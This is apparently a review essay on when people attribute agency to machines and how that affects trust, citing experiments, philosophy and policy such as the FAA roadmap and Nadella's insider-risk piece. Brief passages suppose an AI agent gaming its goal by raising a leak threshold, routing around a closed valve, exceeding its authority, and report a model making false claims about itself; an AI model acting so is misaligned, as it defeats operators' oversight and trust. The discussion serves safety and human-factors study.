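| The same task in a brain scanner (23 people, 1 to 5) | Predictable: 1.58 | Unpredictable: 2.73 |
| Robot answering questions (55 people, 1 to 5) | Mostly no: 1.26; mostly yes: 1.57 | Even mix: 1.87 |
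| Videos of a robot (63 people, 1 to 7) | No reward: 1.65 | Reward: 2.20 |

People attributed more agency to the unpredictable gadgets every time. Liking does not explain this, because people found those gadgets less attractive and less efficient than the predictable ones. People also don't seem to think of unpredictability as a human trait, since most of the 39 people in a follow-up survey said that predictable movement was more typical of a human.

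Individually, the experiments are less convincing. The museum robot with an even mix of answers scored significantly higher than the one that mostly said no, but not significantly higher than the one that mostly said yes. Paying people to predict the other robot's actions did not raise their ratings of its mind significantly more than their combined ratings of unrelated qualities such as efficiency and strength, so the payment may have made them rate the robot a little higher in general. Most of the averages are also close to the bottom of the scale, so unpredictability made people slightly less sure that a gadget had no mind but did not convince them that it had one.

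In the last study, Waytz and colleagues showed 42 people videos of a dog, a robot, an alarm clock and moving shapes, and told them to think of two in human terms and to describe the other two objectively. Participants felt slightly better able to understand and predict the two they had humanised. The study did not test whether their predictions were accurate.

A machine's failures can prompt people to see agency in it. A leak detector that sounds at every leak and at no other time gives its operator nothing to explain. If it starts raising alarms at odd hours, she has to explain them, and she can always suppose that the detector is being difficult. That explanation may make her feel that she understands the detector better, when she should be looking for a meter whose readings have drifted.

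However, the effect should depend on whether the operator can predict the errors, not just on how many there are. A detector that sounds every time a pump starts is often wrong, but the operator soon learns when to expect the false alarms. A machine that is always right can still surprise its operator.

Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied airline pilots in the 1990s, used the term *perceived animacy* for the impression that a machine has a will of its own. An autopilot has many modes, and it switches between them without a new command, for instance when the aircraft approaches an altitude that the pilot entered some time ago. The only sign may be a few letters that change on a display. Each change follows from the system's rules and earlier instructions, but a pilot who has forgotten the instruction or missed the letters can get this impression because the aircraft does something that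 nobody has just told it to do.

Sarter and Woods traced the impression of agency to automation that can act without immediate instructions and gives little feedback about what it is doing. Their account fits the experiments on gadgets, but it suggests a different remedy. Reducing errors can make an unreliable detector seem less wilful, whereas a reliable autopilot needs a display that shows the pilot what the autopilot is about to do and why.

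### Social responses to computers

People also behave socially towards machines not designed to seem human. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University argued that "computers are social actors", meaning that people apply social rules to computers without thinking about it. In one of their experiments, participants worked with a computer and then answered questions about how well it had performed. Those who answered on the same computer rated it more favourably than those who answered on a different one, much as people are kinder about a colleague when speaking to her directly.

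Metzgar's slides, *Attributions of Mind to Humans and AI*, list similar findings. People helped a computer that had helped them, applied gender stereotypes to a computer based on its voice, and hesitated to switch off or hit a robot. These responses may be automatic and independent of what people believe about the machine, so they are poor evidence that anyone attributes a mind to it.

People's social responses to computers may also wear off. In 2023 Evelien Heyselaar published a direct replication of the original work from the early 1990s, and its participants did not treat a desktop computer as if it were a person. She suggested that the theory may hold only for new kinds of technology. A single failed replication cannot show that familiarity is the reason, and it does not show how people respond to machines that talk. Still, the early results may not describe operators who have used computers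 all their lives.

### Mental states and language models

Language models hold fluent conversations about almost anything, so they give people far more human cues than a desktop computer does. In a 2024 paper that Metzgar cites, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming found that two thirds of US adults were willing to attribute some conscious experience to ChatGPT, and that people who used it more attributed more experience to it. The two thirds include everyone who did not completely rule out the possibility, so the figure mostly measures how few people were certain that ChatGPT has no experience.

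Later surveys separate thinking from feeling. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, asked 529 people about ChatGPT and other beings. They rated its thinking above that of infants, animals and robots but below that of adults, and its experience below that of everything except robots. This is hard to reconcile with the survey in which the most agentic AI system was rated level with a chicken. The two surveys probably covered different abilities, and people will rate a language model highly on any list that includes reasoning or knowledge.

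*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on whether a short message can change such ratings. In November 2024, the researchers assigned 470 US adults without expertise in AI to watch one of three videos or none. All three were under five minutes long and had the same narrator, introduction and explanation of how models learn from data. One presented language models as machines that predict the next word, another as tools with many uses, and the third as companions. The companion script compares talking to a model with talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you", as quoted in an earlier report of the experiment, *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025).

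Participants then rated how capable language models are of 40 things, from doing computations to feeling tired, on a scale of 1 to 7. Those who had seen the companion video gave an average of 2.76, and the other three groups together gave 2.40. The companion video raised ratings of cognitive capacities (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), but not of bodily ones such as hunger. The machine and tool videos had no detectable effect on these ratings. The companion video's effect remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities it had mentioned, so participants were probably not just repeating what it had suggested.

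They repeated the experiment with 604 people in August 2025, using ten of the capacities, and the companion video again raised the ratings. Five of the ten are closely related to agency: having free will, thoughts, intentions and beliefs, and being self-aware. Across all groups, ratings for these five averaged 2.14 in 2024 and 2.19 in 2025. Ratings for the other five, which included remembering, reasoning and having intelligence, averaged 5.58 in 2024 and 5.22 in 2025. Most participants evidently thought that a language model knows and remembers things, but few thought that it has a will.

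Other evidence on messages and familiarity is mixed. Stone varied whether a news story described language models in human terms or as computation, and found no effect on what people attributed to ChatGPT. A written story may influence people less than a video that presents AI as a caring friend. In the 2025 experiment, people who had seen the companion video rated cognitive capacities lower if they had already worked through some of a model's answers, half of which were wrong. This seems to conflict with Colombatto and Fleming's finding that heavier users attribute more to ChatGPT. But people who already think of ChatGPT as conscious may choose to use it more, and the experiment exposed participants to far more mistakes than users normally see.

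### Belief or a way of talking

In a survey that Waytz and colleagues cite, 79% of people said they scold their computers and 73% said they curse them. Few of them can think that the computer is listening. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Thom Hawkins describes a chess-playing robot that broke a boy's finger at a tournament. An organiser said that the robot's operators must have overlooked some flaws and that the boy had moved too soon. Someone wrote on the messaging service Telegram that the robot "did not like such a rush". The writer may have believed this, or may have used it as shorthand for the arm closing on the boy's hand when he moved early.

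Questionnaires have the same ambiguity. In one experiment, Waytz and colleagues told participants to take the questions literally, and they still gave unpredictable gadgets higher ratings. The researchers also scanned participants' brains, reasoning that people who really attribute minds to gadgets should use the brain regions they use to think about other people's minds. One such region, at the front of the brain, was more active when participants rated unpredictable gadgets than when they rated predictable ones. Waytz and colleagues concluded that seeing a mind in a gadget "may not be mere metaphor". They were right to be cautious because, as they acknowledge, the same region also responds to prediction errors and rewards. A participant could also use that region to consider whether a gadget has a mind and decide that it has none.

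A more direct method is to ask people whether they think the mental states they attribute to robots are real. Datteri (2025), in *Folk-Ontological Stances Towards Robots and Psychological Human Likeness*, argues for studying these beliefs separately from the words people use. Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026), in *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic*, tried this in a pilot study with 66 people. Participants were more inclined to deny that today's robots really have mental states than to deny that robots ever could. The sample is small, but the result suggests that someone can say a robot wants to pass while believing it has no wants.

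Behaviour can reveal assumptions that people would not report. Law and colleagues designed a task that people can complete only if they treat a robot as an object, for example by picking it up and moving it. They expected people who implicitly saw the robot as an agent to have trouble, especially when it was active. Metzgar's experiment varied only whether conversation partners were described as human or as AI. The 23 participants spoke with the same AI system in every case, but they said more to the supposed humans and felt more connected to them. They did not treat a talking machine as a person once they knew what it was, although they may still have credited it with some goals.

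The most useful way to test whether an operator attributes agency to a machine would be to examine what she expects and does. If she says that the detector hates the new pump, an interviewer could ask what would happen if a technician replaced the flow meter or a colleague took over the desk. If she expects the new meter to stop the alarms and the colleague to make no difference, her remark is shorthand for a fault, and she will probably call the technician. If she expects the detector to behave better for a colleague it likes, or leaves the meter alone because she thinks the detector is only in a mood, she has attributed agency to it in a way that affects her work.

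## Whether seeing agency in a machine is a mistake

Treating a machine as an agent may not always be a mistake, though it is one when an operator leaves a faulty meter alone because she thinks her leak detector is in a mood. Some philosophers argue that trusting a machine is confused, because trust presumes goodwill or commitment and machines have neither. Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind, held that treating something as an agent is justified when doing so predicts its behaviour well. Both views could be right, because someone can think a chess program is trying to win without thinking it wishes her well.

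### Trust and mere reliance

The argument against trusting machines runs as follows:

1. Trusting someone, as opposed to merely relying on them, means counting on their goodwill or their commitment.
2. Machines have no goodwill and no commitments.
3. Trusting a machine is therefore a category mistake, like asking what a number weighs.

Philosophers in this debate use "reliance" to mean counting on something, not only acting on what it indicates. "Mere reliance" is a clearer name for this.

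The distinction between trust and reliance goes back to Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them, but Baier thinks he would not have let them down. People can also keep relying on someone they no longer trust. After someone has poisoned food in the local shop, customers may have to keep buying there. They can rely on new guards to frighten off poisoners, and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits, but they trust him only if they also believe that he does not want them harmed. Baier describes trust as accepted vulnerability to another's "possible but not expected ill will". Lee and See's definition of trust in automation also requires vulnerability, but leaves out goodwill.

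Trust does not always seem to require goodwill. An operator may trust a colleague who dislikes her to relieve her at six, because he has agreed to do it. The philosopher Katherine Hawley (2014) proposed that trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. Her account fits this case and also explains why Kant's neighbours would have had no grounds for complaint, since he had never committed to keeping time for them.

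Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) applies the distinction to AI, in reply to a European Commission expert group that wanted people to trust the technology itself as well as its makers. Ryan compares three accounts of trust. On the rational account, trust is a prediction that someone will do what we count on them to do. The affective account adds goodwill, and the normative account adds an expectation about what the person ought to do. Ryan argues that AI meets only the rational account, which he considers a description of mere reliance. His main evidence is that a computer that won't start, or a dog that tears up the couch, can disappoint its owner but not betray her. He also borrows Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions, so they may find him reliable without finding him trustworthy.

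These examples show that trust between people can involve more than prediction, but not that every other use of the word is wrong. *Trust in Medical AI* (2025) answers the objection by distinguishing trust between people from trust between people and AI systems, while holding that the two share a core of reliance, adherence to ethical principles, and vulnerability to risk. If the dispute were only about the word "trust", engineers could stop using it and carry on as before.

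But trust can also influence a person in a way it cannot influence a machine. Ryan draws on Karen Jones's view that the person we trust is moved by the thought that we are counting on her. This helps explain why people can reasonably trust others more than their record supports, as when they make a peace treaty with a party that has broken earlier agreements. An operator who trusts a new colleague with the night shift may make him more careful. Trusting her leak detector will not make it work better, so she has no reason to trust it more than the evidence supports.

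### Whether machines lack goodwill

Hardly anyone would dispute that a leak detector has no goodwill, but the same claim needs more defence for language models, which can discuss a user's interests and act on them. Ryan argues that developers may program AI to imitate emotional reactions, but it feels nothing, so its decisions do not matter to it. He limited his argument to systems built for specific tasks, because more general AI was still speculative in 2020.

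*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) divides the question by distinguishing deep mental states from shallow ones. A state is deep if having it depends on how a system works inside, and shallow if it depends mainly on what the system tends to do. Mental imagery is fairly deep. Some people who report having no mental images can still solve puzzles about rotating objects, and we say that they manage without images, not that they have unusual ones. Wanting is shallower. If a colleague buys lottery tickets every week, we can say that he wants to win without examining his brain.

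Goodwill seems to have a shallow part, which is a stable tendency to put the user's interests first, and a deeper part, which is caring about the user. A language model could have that tendency, and observers could test for it, but Ryan's argument depends on caring. Commitment divides in a similar way. A model might keep to its instructions in many different situations, but people who make a commitment also become answerable for it, and nobody can usefully blame a model. Shevlin concedes that everyday standards for attributing beliefs and desires may not support the more demanding kind of trust that suits full moral agents.

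Ryan's practical worry is that calling a machine trustworthy lets its makers avoid responsibility for what it does. Andreas Matthias had argued that nobody controls a learning machine well enough to be fairly held responsible for its actions. Ryan replies that a company must ensure that the products it sells do no harm, even if they make decisions the company didn't expect. This seems right whether or not the machine has goals.

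### Misplaced trust and attributed intent

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion is too strong. Someone who trusts a swindler counts on goodwill that doesn't exist, but she still trusts him. An operator who believes that her detector means well is in a similar position, except that the detector is incapable of goodwill. Her attitude is still trust, though it rests on a false belief, so "misplaced trust", a term that Ryan quotes from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, describes it better than "category mistake" does.

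Ryan takes one example from Herman Tavani, who imagines a future self-driving car with a robot chauffeur called Johnny. Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital, and he tells Johnny to drive through a red light. The robot does not comply and resists when he tries to take the controls. Tavani says he would feel let down, but that it would be unfair to accuse Johnny of betrayal, because its program allowed it to do nothing else. He would have trusted the robot too much because he was wrong about what it would do in an emergency.

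Jacovi and colleagues count automation as AI only if the user attributes intent to it. They call trust without that attribution "reliance", as when someone counts on a stool to hold her weight. One odd result is that if two operators use the same leak detector and only one attributes intent to it, only that operator is using AI. Jacovi and colleagues also hold that automation has no real intent, so in their view trust in AI always involves a false attribution. An advantage of their definition is that such trust can still be warranted, because a person can be wrong about a machine's inner life and still judge its performance well.

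### A climbing rope and a maker's purpose

C. Thi Nguyen, another philosopher, rejects the premise that trust presumes goodwill or commitment. In his account, to trust something is to take an unquestioning attitude towards it. A climber who trusts her rope has stopped asking whether it will hold, which frees her to think about the next move. She doesn't believe the rope cares about her or has promised her anything. She could also rely on a rope without trusting it, for example if she had to climb down on a frayed one and worried all the way.

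Nguyen's account describes control rooms well. An operator with a dozen systems to watch has to stop questioning most of them, and she trusts a detector when she no longer thinks about its silence. But the account also makes trust look close to complacency. The two differ in when the operator asks questions. A sensible climber inspects the rope before she sets off and again after a fall, and otherwise doesn't question it. An operator can likewise check the detector at set times, and again after a software update or a change to the line. Ryan could reply that not questioning a rope is only a habit. Even so, that habit is what goes wrong when a detector fails silently, so it deserves a name, and most people would call it "trust".

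Another reply is that trust does involve purposes, but they can be those of the people who made the machine. A detector has no aims, but its designers built it to find leaks, and an operator can count on that purpose. *Beyond the algorithm* describes a version of this view developed by the philosophers Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp. They hold that an AI system has obligations that come from its functions. Its designer intended some of these functions, and others come from a history of successful performance. A system is as trustworthy as it can be if it is strongly disposed to fulfil the obligations that come from both kinds of function. Goodwill can strengthen trustworthiness but isn't necessary for it.

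Ryan could accept part of this reply, since he has no objection to trusting the individuals and companies behind AI. Discussing an example from Buechner and Tavani, he argues that people who bid in an eBay auction trust the company to deal with fraud and merely rely on the website to work. But resting everything on the maker's purpose is a problem because that purpose does not guarantee the result. A supplier may want its detector to find small leaks and still fail to build one that does. The gap between purpose and result can be wider when developers train AI on examples, because they choose the examples and the training goal but do not write the resulting rules. An operator who trusts the supplier therefore still has to find out what the product does.

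### The intentional stance

Dennett's argument defends treating machines as agents, which is less than trusting them:

1. Treating a system as an agent is justified when doing so predicts its behaviour well.
2. Doing so predicts the behaviour of some machines well.
3. Treating those machines as agents is therefore justified.

Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do. In the physical stance, one works from its materials and the laws of nature. In the design stance, one assumes that it will do what it was designed to do, as most people do with an alarm clock. In the intentional stance, one works out what the thing ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and then predicts that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires.

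Critics object that a prediction can succeed even if the beliefs and desires behind it are imaginary. Jerry Fodor thought beliefs are real structures in the brain with parts that combine in particular ways, so a machine could behave exactly as if it had beliefs without having any. Dennett answered that the intentional stance succeeds because it identifies "real patterns" in behaviour that people would miss if they never spoke of beliefs. Others say that a language model "just" predicts the next word. Shevlin replies that one can describe almost any complex system at several levels. We can describe the nerve cells that respond to cold and still say correctly that the body is monitoring its temperature. Similarly, describing a model's arithmetic doesn't by itself show that the model has no goals.

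Murray Shanahan and his colleagues suggest a compromise in which people treat a language model as playing a role. A user can then predict what the character will say without believing that anyone is behind it. Shevlin questions this because characters in a play behave consistently thanks to actors and authors who have intentions. If nothing in the model has intentions, its consistency needs another explanation. Training on human writing may be enough to explain early models, whose personality changed from one passage to the next. He finds this explanation less convincing for models that developers have tuned to keep one personality and that search for information and act on what they find. He proposes that belief comes in degrees and along several dimensions, so a language model might have more of it than a chess computer but less than a person.

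An operator can use the intentional stance without settling this, provided she takes "justified" to mean justified as a method of prediction. She mainly needs to know how well the method works on a particular machine, including a faulty one.

### Four machines

A thermostat set to 20 degrees is one of the simplest cases. Someone can correctly predict that it will switch on the heating by saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes the room is at 18. From the design stance, they can make the same prediction in fewer words by saying that the thermostat closes a circuit when the temperature falls below the setting. Saying that the thermostat wants something is harmless here but adds nothing.

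Suppose the thermostat controls the boiler through a relay, an electrically operated switch, and the relay jams in the on position. The boiler keeps running after the room passes 20 degrees. Someone who sticks to the intentional stance has to conclude that the thermostat still believes the room is cold or now wants it warmer. She might warm the sensor with her hand or turn down the dial, but neither would stop the boiler. Someone who knows how the parts connect will suspect the relay and cut the power.

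The intentional stance can still predict what a system will do when its information is false, because people also act rationally on false beliefs. If a draught cools a thermostat's sensor, one can say that the thermostat wrongly believes the room is cold, and correctly predict that it will overheat the room. The stance fails when parts break, because it assumes that the system still acts on what it believes. Leak detectors can have both kinds of error. When a flow meter drifts, an operator may say that the detector thinks oil is missing, which predicts the alarm and directs her to the readings. When the program crashes, the same reasoning suggests that the detector is silent because it believes the line is sound. Nothing on the screen contradicts this, so she could miss a leak.

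Chess programs are a much better case for Dennett, who often used them. Nobody at the board can calculate a program's next move from its code. But a player who assumes that the program understands the position and wants to win will expect it to take an undefended queen. She can also predict that a strong program will beat her, without knowing how it will do so. The method sometimes fails even in normal play. Some older programs looked only a fixed number of moves ahead, and would give away pieces to push an unavoidable loss beyond that limit. A person who wanted to win would not do this, and only someone who knew about the limit could predict it. The method also applies only to the game. Someone who assumed that the chess robot in Hawkins's essay wanted to win could have predicted its moves, but not that its arm would close on a boy's finger.

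An observer has fewer alternatives to attributing goals when the machine is an AI agent, meaning a language model that can use tools and work for hours towards a goal. Suppose a pipeline company asks one to reduce the number of false leak alarms by morning. No engineer can list the steps it will take, but someone who treats it as wanting fewer false alarms can predict that it will look for the alarm records, try another copy if it cannot open the first, and return to the task after an interruption. The design stance is little help in making these predictions, because the developers did not write a rule for each step.

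The intentional stance can still fail badly with agents. Shevlin describes a 2025 test in which the AI company Anthropic had a version of its Claude model run a vending machine business in its offices. The model kept its accounts very poorly. It also claimed to have visited an address in person, and said it would wear a blue blazer and a red tie to deliver goods. Someone who assumed that the model wanted to make a profit and that it knew what it was would have predicted none of this. Models have improved greatly since then, but a model's statements about itself are still weak evidence of its goals or abilities, because a system trained on human writing will produce talk of plans and feelings whether or not it has any.

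### Goals and good intentions

An observer also has to decide which goal to attribute. The pipeline agent might be trying to distinguish leaks from pump starts, or only to reduce the number of alarms. If it improves the software overnight and alarms become rarer, either goal could explain the result. But if the agent finds that the quickest way to cut alarms is to raise the detection threshold, which would make the software miss small leaks as well, the two goals lead to different predictions about what it will do. Evidence that an agent pursues a goal skilfully does not show that the operator would approve of the goal, and an agent with the wrong goal is more dangerous if it is skilful.

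Good intentions would not be enough either. Baier imagines a babysitter who decides the nursery would look better in purple and paints it. She writes that he has acted in an untrustworthy way, however great his goodwill, because he took on more than the parents had entrusted to him. An agent that shut down a pipeline to prevent a leak might likewise pursue exactly the goal the company wanted and still exceed its authority.

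An operator therefore needs separate evidence for three claims: that the agent pursues some goal, that the goal is the one she has in mind, and that the agent will stay within its limits while pursuing it. A fluent, helpful manner is not strong evidence for any of them. Dennett's argument supports only the first, while Baier's account of trust depends mostly on the other two.

### "Avoid personification" and insider risks

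The US aviation regulator, the FAA, holds that AI should be treated as an algorithm or computer, not as a human. This principle, "Avoid Personification", is one of seven guiding principles in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which the agency released quietly at a meeting of specialists in July 2024, according to the trade publication The Air Current.

The FAA gives two main reasons. The first is that when automation takes over a task from a pilot, responsibility for that task moves to the system's designer, but talk of AI as a person can suggest that it has moved to the AI. The second is that pilots who think of an automated system as human may expect it to fail as a human would, when its failures are "notably different". Pilots need a sound understanding of the system's modes and of how it fails. The FAA also wants them to understand that they cannot reason or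 negotiate with the system.

The roadmap applies the principle to its own language. It says that AI can perform autopilot functions but "cannot be a copilot" or a member of the crew, although it can affect what the crew have to do. The roadmap also avoids speaking of trust in AI and refers instead to the designer's responsibility for showing that the system is safe.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, seems to recommend the opposite in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), where he argues that companies should treat the most advanced models as they treat powerful insiders. Security specialists use "insider" for someone with authorised access. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, defines an insider as a person who betrays trust. On that definition, calling a model an insider implies the kind of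 relationship that Ryan says machines cannot have.

Nadella's reasons do not depend on models having motives. He says that models are not "necessarily malicious", but that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control. Nobody can trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or weights the way engineers could trace older software's behaviour to a particular piece of code. He therefore wants companies to keep the controls on a model's access and actions outside the model, and he thinks the best system lets a company "trust the model the least". An authorised person should be able to stop a model mid-task, and no model should be the only check on its own work. Every important action should leave a record that people can read and nobody can alter.

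This is quite different in tone from Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025), which eleven months earlier had urged organisations to treat AI as "a teammate, not a threat", although it also called for controls. Both comparisons liken AI to a person, but thinking of it as a teammate encourages people to share information with it freely, while thinking of it as an insider encourages them to limit its access.

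The FAA and Nadella agree on more than their language suggests. Both want people to remain responsible, and neither wants safety to depend on the system's good character. They differ partly because they have different machines in mind. The FAA's roadmap is mainly about aircraft components with a defined function, and it treats systems that keep learning in use as a subject for research. Nadella is writing about agents that can access a company's data and act on it. The FAA assigns responsibility to the designer and the developer unless the law provides otherwise, while Nadella stresses that the company using a model remains responsible despite its supplier's assurances.

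An operator who took the word "insider" literally would create a real conflict. Companies watch human insiders for resentment or money trouble, and deter them with the threat of dismissal or prison. A model has no debts and no career, so these methods don't apply to it. It may also make an error that no employee would make, and repeat it at a thousand sites at once if they all run the same model. The comparison supports keeping records, limiting access and having an emergency stop, all of which work whatever the reason for the failure. It is little help in predicting how a model will fail, and the FAA's warning applies to such predictions.

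### How denying agency can mislead

The FAA's advice is weaker for systems whose behaviour comes from training. The FAA wants pilots to understand how automation malfunctions, but it acknowledges in the same roadmap that a neural network may have thousands of weights that nobody can trace to a requirement, and that engineers may be unable to identify the system's anomalous behaviour. Saying that such a system is "just a computer" is true but not very informative. The FAA responds sensibly by starting with less dangerous uses and requiring extensive tests. A company that gives an agent wide powers before doing such tests can't rely on the claim that the agent is just a tool.

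Operators may also draw the wrong conclusion from the slogan. People expect a tool to stop when something blocks it. If a technician closes a valve for maintenance, an ordinary controller will hold its output or raise an alarm. An agent instructed to keep oil flowing might look for another route, or have another program open the valve. An operator who has learned never to think of machines as having goals may not anticipate this, so she may lock one valve when she should withdraw the agent's access to all of them. She can ask what something with that goal and that access would do next without believing that the agent feels determined.

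The FAA's principle could allow her question if "personification" meant attributing human feelings, human failures or responsibility, rather than any description in terms of goals. The operator will also need the design stance, sometimes within the same shift. If the agent stops sending reports at two in the morning, she should check whether it is still running, because the program may have crashed. She shouldn't assume, as she might with an experienced colleague, that it is busy and would call if anything were wrong.

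## Whether attributing agency changes how much people trust

Operators can use an AI agent's apparent goals to predict what it will do next, but seeing a mind in a machine may also lead people to trust it too much. The usual claim is that anthropomorphism causes overtrust, meaning trust that exceeds what a system can do. This is true only if humanlike features make people attribute more of a mind to the machine, that attribution raises their trust, and the raised trust is too high.

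Few experiments vary both how humanlike a machine seems and how reliable it is, and also record whether people rely on it. Some only ask people how humanlike they find the machine and look for a correlation with trust. Some record what people say about their trust, but not whether they rely on the machine. The most serious limitation is that many experiments keep the machine's reliability the same throughout.

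Suppose a leak detector catches 90% of leaks, but only 60% after it develops a fault. Without a voice, an operator correctly expects both rates. If the company gives the detector a friendly voice, she might expect 95% before the fault and 65% after it. Her trust is then five points too high, but it still falls when the detector gets worse. Or she might expect 90% and 85%, so that her trust is accurate before the fault and 25 points too high afterwards. A researcher who tested the detector only before the fault would find a small problem in the first case and none in the second, although the second is far more dangerous.

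### A car called Iris

For *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car. Others had a car that could control its own steering and speed, while an experimenter explained its features and told them what was about to happen. A third group had the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a gender and a recorded human voice, which replaced the experimenter and followed nearly the same script.

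After a first drive, participants rated how smart the car was and how well it could feel its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. On a scale of 0 to 10, the ordinary car averaged 2.63, the self-driving car 5.86, and Iris, the self-driving car with a name, gender and voice, 7.30. These additions therefore led people to attribute more of these abilities to the car. The two self-driving cars differed by 0.65 standard deviations (the effect size *d*).

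On a second drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit the car. The researchers combined the participants' questionnaire answers with their change in heart rate and how startled they looked on video. On this combined measure, people trusted Iris more than the car without a voice (d = 0.48). The difference in how calm they were during the crash was larger (d = 0.68). Questionnaire answers alone did not differ significantly between the two self-driving cars (p = 0.14).

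The researchers also recorded how much of the time drivers looked away from the simulator, which is closer to a measure of complacency than staying calm in a crash. Drivers looked away 2.8% of the time without the voice and 2.7% with it. Hardly anyone looked away during such a short drive, so the measure could have missed a real effect, but there was no sign that Iris made people less watchful.

The link between attribution and trust also came partly from the questions themselves, because rating a car as smart and good at planning a route is already in large part a judgment of its competence. The largest rise in these ratings, from 2.63 to 5.86, came from giving the car a real ability to drive itself.

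Participants blamed Iris, the car with a voice, less for the crash than they blamed the car without one (d = 0.44). This seems to conflict with Gray and colleagues' finding that people think characters with more agency deserve more punishment. Waytz and colleagues suggest that a driver who seems competent gets less blame when somebody else is clearly at fault. They did not test a crash that the car could have avoided.

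Waytz and colleagues also did not vary how well the car drove. People whose car had no voice may have trusted it too little, in which case the voice brought their trust closer to what the car's driving warranted. Waytz and colleagues treat the added trust as a benefit, since a self-driving car is of little use if nobody will ride in it. General Motors paid for part of the research.

### Where humanlike design makes no difference

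Results for other machines are mixed. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023) describes a meta-analysis by Yee and others of 25 studies published between 1996 and 2005. Giving automation a humanlike face explained about 2% of the variation in what people said about it and about 2% in behavioural measures. Making the face more realistic improved people's opinions slightly and did not affect their behaviour. Yee and others worried that even these small effects might come from participants doing what they thought the experimenters wanted.

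In later experiments, the result depended on the setting and the user. A photograph of a young female doctor increased trust in a medical phone app among young people but not older people. Humanlike features did not change how people behaved towards a simulated bomb-disposal robot, a drone searching for potholes or an industrial robot. In another study, participants found an industrial robot's face distracting and said they trusted the robot less because of it. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes a simulation in which people guided aircraft away from collisions with advice from an automated agent. Making the agent more humanlike had no significant effect on trust, though the researchers wondered whether their avatar had been humanlike enough.

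However, *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of research on human-robot interaction that found a robust positive effect of anthropomorphism on trust. The findings may differ because human features matter more for robots that people meet socially than for technical equipment. If so, the effect should be among the weakest in control rooms.

### When the machine gets worse

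In *Almost Human* (2016), de Visser, Monfort and colleagues report three experiments in which participants received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. They found that trust in the more humanlike advisers was more resistant to breaking down, especially when there was more uncertainty. They call this resistance "trust resilience".

Resilience is useful when a good system makes one mistake, but in these experiments the advice was getting worse. Trust that stayed high had partly stopped following performance, as with the operator who still expects 85% from a detector that now catches 60%. These experiments are the best evidence that humanlike design can make trust unwarranted. The differences between the agents largely disappeared when the researchers added humanlike behaviour meant to repair trust, so an agent's behaviour after an error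 may matter more than its appearance.

A replication, *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* (Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl, 2024), found much less than the original study. In it, 60 people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words, with advice from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The advice was right 100% of the time at first, then 67.5%, 50% and finally 0%. Trust declined somewhat differently for the different agents, but there was little evidence that it was resilient for any of them. The sample was small, but each participant got advice from all four agents, which makes differences easier to detect.

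Carter and colleagues ran an experiment that separates a humanlike appearance from useful information. They had 98 undergraduates identify ships through a simulated submarine periscope, with advice from a system called SAM. SAM was right half the time overall, but it was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. A participant who noticed the pattern could accept its advice in clear weather and reject it in fog.

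Some participants saw SAM as a humanoid robot and others saw a camera lens. SAM spoke in a monotone, in a voice that rose and fell at random, or in a voice that fell when SAM was right and rose, as if asking a question, on whichever part of its answer was wrong. Participants rated the robot as more humanlike than the lens, but there was no evidence that its appearance affected stated trust, confidence in accepted advice, or how accurately people accepted and rejected that advice. This time, an unconvincing avatar cannot explain the result. Both varying voices seemed more humanlike than the monotone, but only the one that signalled SAM's errors improved the trust measures.

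The informative voice identified SAM's errors perfectly, which no real system can do. A light that turned amber at every error might have worked as well, and Carter and colleagues say that the medium should not matter as long as it helps people predict failures. Every version of SAM had a male name and a human voice, so the experiment did not test what would happen without them. The results suggest that a leak detector's voice would help if it sounded doubtful during pump starts, when the detector is least reliable, and would do little for trust otherwise.

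### Random advice from a robot

People can over-rely on a machine whether or not it seems human. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone mission with 135 participants. They saw a rapid series of images marked as containing enemies or civilians, then had to recall how one had been marked. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, though the participants did not know this. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

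When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answer 58% of the time. Their first answers were right in 72% of trials, and accuracy fell to 54% after the robot disagreed, so they would have done much better by ignoring it. Since the advice was worthless, the experiment could show that people relied on it too much without varying its reliability.

Half of the participants saw the robot as a life-sized humanoid in the same room, and the others saw it projected on a screen. People rated the physical robot as slightly more alive and more intelligent, but they followed both versions equally often. In a second experiment, Holbrook and colleagues compared virtual robots and found that people trusted the most humanlike one modestly more than the least humanlike. But people reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed with them, whichever version they saw.

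Participants' uncertainty explains more of their deference to the robot than its human likeness does. On average, they were only 55% confident in their first answers, and those who deferred to the robot had been less confident than those who did not. They never learned whether they or the robot had been right, so the robot's mistakes could not reduce their trust. Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent were also more likely to defer to it.

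### Language models that speak, sympathise or seem clever

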